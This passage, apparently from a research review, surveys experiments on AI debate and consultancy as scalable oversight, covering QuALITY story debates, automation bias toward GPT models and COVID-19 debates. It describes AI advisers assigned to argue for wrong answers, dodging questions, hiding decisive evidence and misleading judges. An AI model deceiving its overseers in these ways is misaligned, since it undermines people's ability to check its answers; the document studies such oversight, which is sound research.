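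But the last of the four experiments found a much simpler remedy than adding a second advocate. Before predicting the vote, half of the participants rated how strong they expected the missing arguments to be. The gap between readers of the two sides shrank from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they rated the missing case only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so the bias seems to come more from neglecting the other side than from underrating it. Debate would therefore face a tougher comparison if judges in consultancy first rated the unseen case, and it might lose some of the advantage it has over ordinary consultancy.

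### Voters on Debate.org

The mock jurors had no stake in the tavern fight or the drugstore, but Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied people who often had strong views on the question. They collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from Debate.org, a website where two users argued for and against a claim, usually over three or more rounds, and other users voted.

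Voters recorded their own position before and after the debate. They also compared the debaters on conduct, spelling and grammar, sources, and how convincing their arguments were. Convincing arguments earned the most points. Many users listed their political and religious ideology on their profiles, along with their positions on issues such as abortion and the death penalty. A simple statistical model could tell liberals from conservatives 92% of the time using only their positions.

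Durmus and Cardie then predicted individual votes in debates between people of different ideologies, such as a liberal and a conservative. They used only voters who shared one debater's ideology. For religious ideology, they took voters who had changed their position and predicted which debater had convinced them. For political ideology, they took all the voters and predicted which debater got more points. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions from the best model of each kind. "Baseline" means always guessing the side that won more often, and "voter" means how well the voter's ideology or opinions matched each debater's.

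| What they predicted | Debates | Baseline | Voter | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the voter's position | Religion | 56.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Who changed the voter's position | All topics | 57.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| Who got more points | Politics | 50.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Who got more points | All topics | 51.8 | 74.0 | 56.9 | 75.2 |

Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. This is clearly true of the points voters awarded. In political debates, knowing which debater shared the voter's ideology was enough to predict the winner four times out of five. But among people who changed their position, the debater who shared their ideology had only a small advantage across all topics and none in debates on religion. Guess and Coppock found a similar split in their experiments, where people's bias showed more clearly in how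 they rated evidence than in whether it changed their views. Durmus and Cardie's two results aren't strictly comparable, though, because the points came from political opponents and the changes of position from religious ones.

The language measures were also crude. They included text length, pronouns, exclamation marks, and whether words had positive or negative associations, none of which shows how good an argument is. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) later added measures of how a debater's claims support one another.

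Even a perfect model that uses only a debate's text has to make the same prediction for everyone who voted on it, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. In political debates, this limited its accuracy to 75.4%, below the accuracy achieved using ideology. About a quarter of those votes therefore went against the majority of comparable voters on the same debate, although everyone had the same text to read.

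### An assigned case and a chosen topic

The voters chose which debates to read and vote on. People who vote on a debate about abortion probably care more about abortion than most people do, and Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis gives reason to expect more bias from them. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so a conservative could reward a fellow conservative without finding the argument convincing. Developers can assign AI debates to judges at random, and AI debaters have no profiles. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how well ideology would predict verdicts on AI debates, even political ones.

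The mock trial, by contrast, probably overstates how much opposing arguments change minds. The students' expectation was minutes old, came from a handful of cases and had no connection to their friends, faith or party, so it was easy to give up. Two advocates might do much less to change a belief that someone has defended for years.

The two results are compatible. Thibaut, Walker and Lind compared two ways of presenting a case, so they could see whether opposed advocates reduced the effect of an expectation. Durmus and Cardie made no such comparison. Ideology might have predicted the votes even better if each voter had read only one debater, which would mean that the debates reduced bias but left much of it in place.

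In 1975, Damaska proposed a way to count correct verdicts, which neither experiment could do. Experimenters would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and list every fact that a careful viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would testify at mock trials, and the experimenters could include a false witness. Some judges would first see clips designed to give them a mistaken idea of what usually happens in such cases. The experimenters would then check each judge's list of findings against the film.

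## Judges with no stake in the answer: debates about unseen stories

Damaska's staged crime would have given experimenters a record to check verdicts against, and a written story can provide one more easily. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran several experiments in which people judged disputes about short stories they hadn't read. These judges had almost no reason to favour either answer, so the results are a baseline for what debate can do when prior beliefs don't interfere.

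### A story that only the debaters can read

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for AI systems. Writers read a whole text, usually a science fiction story from the 1950s to the 1970s, and wrote multiple-choice questions about it. For each question, the researchers gave five people 45 seconds each to find the answer by skimming or searching the text. The questions that most of these people got wrong form the hard set, which is about half of the 6,737 questions. Other people, who read the text with no time limit, got 89% of the hard questions right by majority vote.

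For a debate, experimenters keep the correct option and one tempting wrong one. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The advocate for the wrong answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that bounty hunters would make such a demand. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who can't search the story has to decide which advocate to believe.

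A team at OpenAI tried debates about hidden texts in 2019 but moved on to physics puzzles because it wanted questions whose concepts would confuse the judge. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that free-form debates on such puzzles didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case.

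### Short arguments that did not help

The first experiments on the story questions found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer each. The writers had at most 500 characters for an argument and picked one to three short extracts from the story as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

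The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the full story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, the extracts raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, and adding the arguments did not improve it further (72%).

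Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. This was reasonable, since one argument in every pair was for a wrong answer, but these workers did no better or worse than those who used the arguments. Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so nobody pointed out its flaws. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this lack of rebuttal was the real problem.

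Their next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added replies in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could again look at the story, and they could abstain. Judges were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time with the arguments and replies, compared with 75% and 17.5% when they saw only the extracts. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments made almost no difference to the share of wrong answers.

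The researchers blamed this more on the questions than on the writing. Some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defended. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the cause, because when the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies from 1 to 10, both sides averaged above 7, and most replies addressed the argument they were attacking.

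### Human debaters and a judge who could ask questions

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software marked genuine quotations so judges knew they were word for word. Judges could question the debaters after each round and decided when to end the debate.

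The judge also gave a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round. The scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and took off a small penalty for each extra round:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who immediately stopped and answered 50% would score −1. The researchers ranked judges on a leaderboard but didn't pay them by score.

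The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for which judges took part). The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, since the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed consultancy only in June. On its own, this result is fairly weak evidence that the second debater helped.

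When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. GPT-4 consultants were also less able to mislead judges, who were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and about 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

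### AI debaters who argued better

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of its argument for each turn. A second copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Both debaters received nearly identical instructions, whichever answer they had to defend.

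The researchers recruited 30 paid judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with other judges and how well they explained their decisions. These 21 made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Transcripts had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether one adviser or two wrote them. Each format had one version where the judge read a finished transcript and another where the judge could ask questions as it was being written.

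| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | 88% | 78% |

*The figures for Khan and colleagues combine the versions with and without questions from the judge.*

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they could not (p = 0.001). Their confidence was also better calibrated in debate. In debates without questions from the judge, judges who were at least 75% confident in an answer were right 94% of the time. On a separate set of 24 questions, judges who saw no transcript were right 60% of the time, so the wording alone helped them a little.

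Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and found similar causes. In consultancies, most errors occurred because the judge failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant (52% in the earlier experiment and 74% in the later one). As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater had overlooked better evidence (46% and 67%).

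This suggests that more skilled debaters would make judges more accurate in debate and more skilled consultants would make them less accurate in consultancy, but the evidence from human judges is limited. When Khan and colleagues used two weaker models as debaters, human judges were less accurate in debate, but the questions were also different. The trend is clearer in their tests with AI judges, who reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive and fewer when consultants were. All of these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to debates between current systems.

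Debate's advantage also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer, and overall accuracy was 74%, then judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant. If those rates held with a consultant who was right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 82%, almost as high as in debate. Judges who knew the consultant was usually right would probably trust the consultant more, which would make them more accurate when the consultant was right but less accurate when the consultant was wrong.

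### Why the later experiments found a benefit

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why debate helped their judges but not those in the 2022 experiments. Their debates could always go on for another round, so debaters knew they might have to defend any claim they made. Their judges could ask questions. And their judges couldn't look at the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

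Later results count against the second explanation. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not the judge could ask questions. This surprised them, because questions should let judges direct the debate to whatever they are unsure about. There is also some evidence against the first explanation, although it comes from AI judges. In Khan and colleagues' tests, those judges did best after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found them equally accurate after one turn and two. People may get more out of a rebuttal than these models did. Still, the hidden story looks like the best of the three explanations. The judges in 2022 could look at the story and the extracts, so they were already right about three times out of four without any arguments, which left debaters less to add.

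The experiments also differed in what they compared. The 2022 studies mainly tested whether arguments helped judges who already had both sides' extracts, while the later studies compared two advocates with one. Neither of the later teams tested human judges who received both sides' quotations without arguments, so the benefit might come mostly from an opponent supplying the quotations the other advocate left out. When Khan and colleagues tried this with AI judges, quotations alone produced much higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, because free argument gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. This matches the 2022 results for Mechanical Turk workers, where extracts helped and arguments added nothing.

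### What verified quotations gave the judge

Khan and colleagues' software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and highlighted exact matches in green and other quotations in yellow. In a survey of 16 of their judges during the trial runs, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't find out. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can present verified evidence. AI judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote.

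But genuine quotations aren't enough if only one side chooses them. In the experiment with human debaters, consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together (402 characters compared with 362), yet judges still did worse with consultants. In debates, the opponent helped by showing what the other side had left out. This worked even though the average human debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

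A quotation is unusually strong evidence here because the story determines the right answer. Characters can lie or be mistaken, but no outside facts could prove the author wrong. In a debate about the death penalty, the same software could confirm that a sentence appears in a published study, but not that the study is sound. A judge who dislikes the conclusion can accept that the quotation is accurate and still reject the study, much as the students did in 1979.

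### Why the gain says little about prior belief

Before each debate, Michael and colleagues recorded the probability that the judge gave each answer. These probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. The judges had never read the stories, which were fiction, so they had no earlier opinion to defend.

High accuracy from such judges doesn't show that they weighed the evidence fairly. Suppose a transcript favours the true answer 9 to 1. An undecided judge who gives it full weight (k = 1 in the earlier formula) ends at 90%, and one who discounts it heavily (k = 0.5) ends at 75%, so both rule correctly. If the same two judges had started by giving the true answer a 20% chance, they would have ended at 69% and 43%, and the second would have ruled wrongly. Verdicts from undecided judges therefore can't be used to detect this discounting, or to measure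 how often debate corrects a mistaken judge, because hardly any of these judges were mistaken at the start.

Judges who know nothing about a story still have expectations about how people behave and how stories usually go, and a debater can exploit them. There is slight evidence that this happened in human debates. Michael and colleagues judged that the dishonest debater had played to a judge's false intuition in 29% of the wrong verdicts, or about seven debates. Khan and colleagues blamed intuition or prior belief for only 5% of the errors in their debates. The two teams may have applied these labels differently, and seven debates are too few to support a firm conclusion.

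These results are still useful as a minimum test. If debate had failed with neutral judges, a hidden text and verified quotations, there would have been little reason to expect it to work on questions that people already argue about. Michael and colleagues did not test judges with strong existing views, and they say debate might behave differently on political or ethical questions. They recommend testing and training human judges on hard questions where the judges hold "strong inaccurate priors" or where the validity of the evidence is difficult to assess. Later experiments tested judges who disagreed about COVID-19 and, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges who began with false beliefs about a technology.

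## Judges who expect the AI to be right

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, outside a laboratory, people using AI are often deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, someone who knows that the model is usually right has a prior belief that its answer is probably correct, even on subjects they know nothing about.

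Expecting the AI to be right can lead to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Recchia and colleagues studied this bias in two experiments, which they presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. They told participants, truthfully, that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

Trusting an AI that is usually right can be sensible. If a model is right on 75% of questions and the judge can only guess, the judge will score 75% by accepting every answer and less by overruling some at random. To score higher, the judge has to work out which answers are wrong.

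### Deferring to the model as a baseline

Earlier research seemed to show that people could work well with an unreliable AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people alone. Participants answered timed questions about stories from QuALITY and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge.

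Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

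With that strategy, the person and the model together can score higher than either would alone. Suppose someone knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest. Together they score 80%, although the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the model improves to 99% on the rest, they score 99.2%, and the person adds almost nothing.

The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The story questions also showed no such pattern, so the success there needs another explanation. Still, a human-AI team that does better than either member alone hasn't necessarily shown any skill at spotting the AI's mistakes.

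### A chat with or without both arguments

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer alone. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

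Participants first gave a probability for each option. Half of them, chosen at random, could then read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option, with a warning that at least one must contain a mistake. The arguments were meant to make people consider the opposite, as in the 1984 experiment. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, without using other sources, and gave a final probability. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

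The main measure of deference was how far each person moved towards the model's answer in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability ÷ (1 − probability))

For a judge who starts at 50%, a shift of 1.07 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and takes the judge to 74%. A shift of 1.60 multiplies the odds by about 5 and takes the judge from 50% to 83%.

| | Saw both arguments | Saw neither |
|---|---|---|
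| Average shift towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The arguments clearly reduced deference to the model. A judge who starts at 50% and knows only that the model is right three times in four should end at 75%, a shift of 1.10 in log-odds. By that standard, people who saw both arguments moved about the right amount, and the others moved too far. This comparison is rough because nobody told participants the model's exact accuracy, and an average can hide large differences between people.

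The evidence that the arguments improved accuracy is much weaker. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. People who saw no arguments scored significantly lower (p = 0.003), while people who saw both arguments did not (p = 0.37). But when Recchia and colleagues compared the two groups' improvement directly, they found no significant difference (p = 0.43).

When the researchers looked separately at the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, people who saw both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Those questions were also only a quarter of the total, so even a 20-point gain on them would raise overall accuracy by just five points.

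On questions where GPT-3.5 was right, Recchia and colleagues did not find a corresponding loss of accuracy. Someone who ends at 74% instead of 83% still gives the same verdict, but gets a worse Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. The researchers explain that the other group scored better because it trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

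It isn't clear that the arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall, participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong (0.80) than when it was right (1.51), but the arguments didn't significantly change this difference (p = 0.48). The arguments may just have made people more sceptical of everything the model said. That would change more verdicts on the wrong answers, because people found those less convincing to begin with.

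### How people caught the model's mistakes

Participants gave the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had been wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to supporting the correct option during the chat. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, combined information from several replies, or did both.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when its explanations were inconsistent. In general, explanations made the 308 participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Looking for inconsistencies will stop working if better models make mistakes without contradicting themselves.

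Reasoning tests did little to identify good judges. Numeracy was weakly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.25), and scores on a newer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were not correlated with it. Neither predicted the main outcomes in the full statistical models, which also accounted for the topic and for differences between people and questions. However, the full models for accuracy produced no usable estimate, so this result mostly concerns how much people changed their probabilities.

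Half the participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if another AI became much more accurate by imitating their questions. Knowing this made no significant difference, and nobody earned the bonus. Since the bonus didn't depend on participants' own answers, the result provides little evidence about the effect of paying judges to be accurate.

### When seeing both sides costs accuracy

Two similar experiments did find a loss when the AI was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), participants checked claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some read GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation, and others read its arguments for and against the claim. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants saw newer models' answers to exam problems in mathematics,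 physics and chemistry, with either a case for the answer or a case for and against it.

| Study | People per condition | How often the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right: one side, both sides | Accuracy when the AI was wrong: one side, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 16 | 22% | 87%, 73% | 35%, 56% |
| Palod and colleagues | 25 | 50% | 74%, 68% | 42%, 53% |

In the first study, the second argument lowered judges' accuracy by 14 points when the AI was right and raised it by 21 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. In the second study, the threshold is about 36%. Both thresholds are rough because the groups were small, but a usable AI system would probably be wrong less often than either threshold.

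The loss may have been larger in the first study because participants who saw both sides didn't know which answer the AI preferred, so they couldn't defer to it. Recchia and colleagues may have found no such loss because they let everyone question the model.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found the same trade-off with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model prefers and an equally capable opponent defends the other. The model preferred the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges did slightly worse with debate than with consultancy when the model was right, but much better when it was wrong.

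Overall accuracy therefore makes opposing arguments look worse as the AI improves, even if they still expose the same share of its mistakes. It is a poor way to score an oversight method, because a judge who accepted every answer would eventually score almost 100% without catching any errors. Kenton and colleagues suggest that noticing when the stronger model is wrong may matter most for training. Experimenters should at least report accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, because how to weigh the two depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

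### Twenty minutes of online research

Recchia and colleagues treat the chat experiment as preliminary in their published paper. In the main study, nobody argued for the other option, but participants could look for evidence themselves. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same four subjects and for at least $840. For each question, the freelancers did the following:

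1. They gave a probability for each option.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which reached the correct option on 36 of the 48 questions. About half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.
3. They gave their probabilities again.
4. They searched online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Final accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it (p = 0.19). The guidance wasn't very good, since subject experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to help on the problems GPT-4 got wrong. Both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer.

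Ten other people answered the questions using only online research. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and its members weren't randomly assigned, so the difference in spread only weakly suggests that seeing the AI's answer moved good and bad researchers towards the same verdicts.

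On average, the research helped. In the group without guidance, it roughly doubled the odds people assigned to the correct answer. But when GPT-4 was wrong, people still became more confident in its answer after researching it. This happened even among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly.

Judging by participants' own accounts, one reason may be that many treated the lack of contradicting information as confirmation. One participant, whose research had not settled a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

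A judge who searches for a contradiction and finds none can reasonably become more confident in the AI's answer. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction 30% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Finding no contradiction then favours the AI's answer by 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. A judge who was 75% confident in the answer should become about 80% confident, even if the answer is wrong.

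The average change across all the wrong answers is harder to explain as sound reasoning. In this example, the 30% of people who find a contradiction should lower their confidence from 75% to 33%, and in log-odds their total fall is larger than everyone else's total rise. More generally, people who judge the strength of evidence correctly should, on average, lower their log-odds on a false answer as they learn more. These participants did the opposite, so they probably gave too much weight to supporting information or to their own failure to find a contradiction. The result depends on only 12 questions, though, and online sources on those may have been unusually misleading.

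### How much one pair of arguments can show about debate

Like the first of the 2022 story experiments, the chat experiment included a debate's opening statements but no rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues say that they did not test stronger methods, such as debate over several turns, and that little can be learned from their results about scalable oversight in general.

More rounds might not have changed much. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, but their judges were AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a fuller format, in which a critic attacks a stronger model's answer, but its judges are also AI systems. It is still unknown whether rebuttals help people who already expect the model to be right.

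The order of events may matter more than the number of rounds. After reading both arguments, participants chatted with GPT-3.5, which could defend its preferred answer again with no opponent there to reply. Participants could also skip the arguments. For both reasons, the experiment may understate how much a persistent opponent would reduce deference.

These results are harder to extend to current models because they come from GPT-3.5, an older model. It was sometimes unable to argue for a false claim, and Si and colleagues found that its two opposing explanations occasionally agreed, which gave away the answer. A current model would argue better for both true and false claims, so judges might catch fewer mistakes even when a capable opponent argues the other side.

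In debate, unlike in this experiment, judges may not know which answer the model prefers, in which case its good record gives them no reason to favour either debater. Recchia and colleagues doubt that developers can always hide the model's preference, because a judge asked whether a powerful model is safe to trust can easily guess what the model would say. They suggest showing judges the model's answer first, to test whether an oversight method still works when judges have a reason to believe that answer.

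## Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The people who chatted with GPT-3.5 had a reason to trust the model, but probably few opinions about contract law or Lojban. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues instead recruited judges who already disagreed about the subject of the debates, COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount.

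### The judges and the claims

The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit Americans who had said they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. In all, 650 people completed a survey about their backgrounds and their views on the pandemic. The researchers narrowed these to 158 and then to 68, keeping people who gave clear, consistent and thorough answers. Of the 68, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Because of this selection, both groups were probably more careful than typical people with the same opinions.

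The 121 claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen out claims that were vague, dated or too easy to judge, then made the final selection by hand. Some claims concerned public disputes, such as whether hydroxychloroquine reliably helps hospital patients. Others were more obscure, such as whether flight led bats to evolve protection against viruses. Judges received claims related to the questions they had answered in the survey.

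A debate session went as follows:

1. The judge said whether the claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of GPT-4o argued, one for "true" and one for "false". The judge then wrote a reply, which could include questions to either debater.
3. This happened three times in all.
4. The judge gave a final answer and confidence rating, and explained the decision.

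In consultancy sessions, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and they took about 11 minutes on average.

The AI advisers could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including unreliable ones that supported the false answer. GPT-4o had expanded the short search extracts into longer passages. Judges had no access to the sources and, unlike judges in the story experiments, had no verified quotations. The researchers found reliable pages much more easily than misleading ones, which probably gave the honest debater better material.

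### Both groups gained about seven points

| Judges | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

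The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. Both figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy, while sceptics were right 69.0% of the time after debate and 64.3% after consultancy. Within debate, each group gained about 7 points. The difference between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate but made sceptics 5 points more accurate.

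The sceptics' margin of 4.7 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). More than half of it existed before anyone argued, because sceptics started at 62.0% in debate sessions and 59.3% in consultancy sessions. They gained only 2 points more in debate than in consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out the two groups' performance while consultancy favours sceptics. Their statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.55 for how much the gap between the groups depends on the format, where 1 means not at all. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 2.74, so the data are compatible with the gap being the same in both formats.

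### Why consultancy misled mainstream judges

The groups differed most when the consultant was wrong. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges gave it up in 46 of 76 sessions, and sceptics in 25 of 64. When the judge and the consultant were both wrong, sceptics switched to the right answer 28% of the time, compared with 9% for mainstream judges. The two groups behaved much more alike when the consultant was right.

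Perhaps people who distrust official health advice also distrust an AI adviser. Distrust was useful in this experiment because the consultant was wrong in about half the sessions. When the consultant was right, 86% of mainstream judges' final answers were correct, compared with 82% of sceptics'. When it was wrong, the figures were 29% and 47%. If those rates held with a consultant who was right nine times out of ten, sceptics would no longer be ahead, with a score of about 78% against 80% for mainstream judges.

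Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong, as it did in the story experiments. Across both groups, judges were right 84% of the time with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. At those rates, judges would be right about 70% of the time with a consultant who was right 70% of the time, the same as with debate. The 10-point lead therefore doesn't mean that debate would beat an ordinary AI assistant by 10 points.

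### Views on the pandemic barely predicted errors

Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, so general scepticism barely predicted who would be wrong on these claims. The sceptics' 7-point gain is good news about people with sceptical views, but it doesn't show that debate overcame their scepticism, because their scepticism may not have caused their errors.

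Many of the claims have no obvious sceptical answer. Someone who believes that the virus came from a laboratory has no reason to be wrong about bats and flight. Even on a disputed subject like masks, a person's general opinion may not determine their answer to a specific question. Rahman and colleagues cite the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, which people who believe masks work could easily misjudge.

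The groups may also have made different mistakes. Their overall accuracy could match even if sceptics were wrong mostly about vaccines and mainstream judges mostly about something else. Researchers could check this by comparing the two groups' first answers claim by claim. If the groups differed on particular claims, researchers could use those claims to test whether debate can correct errors that come from a person's wider outlook.

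A judge's first answer to each claim measures their prior belief more directly than their group does. The judge's first answer was wrong in 165 of the 448 debates, and these 165 show how often debate corrected a mistake.

### Fewer harmful reversals, but no more corrective ones

The next table shows how often judges changed their answers. The session counts for debate follow from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues published.

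| Judge's change of answer | Debate | Consultant argued for the truth | Consultant argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 45% of 165 | 75% of 83 | 19% of 90 |
| Right to wrong | 15% of 283 | 10% of 135 | 51% of 140 |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of judges who began with the wrong answer: 45% in debate and 46% in consultancy, counting honest and dishonest consultants together. But consultancy misled 31% of the judges who began with the right answer, about twice the rate in debate. Debate's entire advantage therefore came from misleading fewer judges who were already right.

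This makes sense because one debater always defends the right answer. But the other defends the mistaken judge's belief, which is probably why debate corrected far fewer mistaken judges than an honest consultant did, and why 55% of the mistaken judges in debates were still wrong at the end.

The debates favoured the truth. Judges who began with the wrong answer were three times as likely to switch as those who began with the right one, whereas random switching would have made the two rates about equal. The pattern was similar for mainstream judges and sceptics. Debate corrected 43% of the mainstream judges who began wrong and misled 13% of those who began right. Among sceptics, it corrected 46% and misled 17%.

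In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched in 133 of 223 sessions (60%) when the consultant argued against their first answer. This result doesn't support the paper's statement that a consultant's disagreement "frequently triggers resistance". Accuracy fell in those sessions because most of the judges had been right at first.

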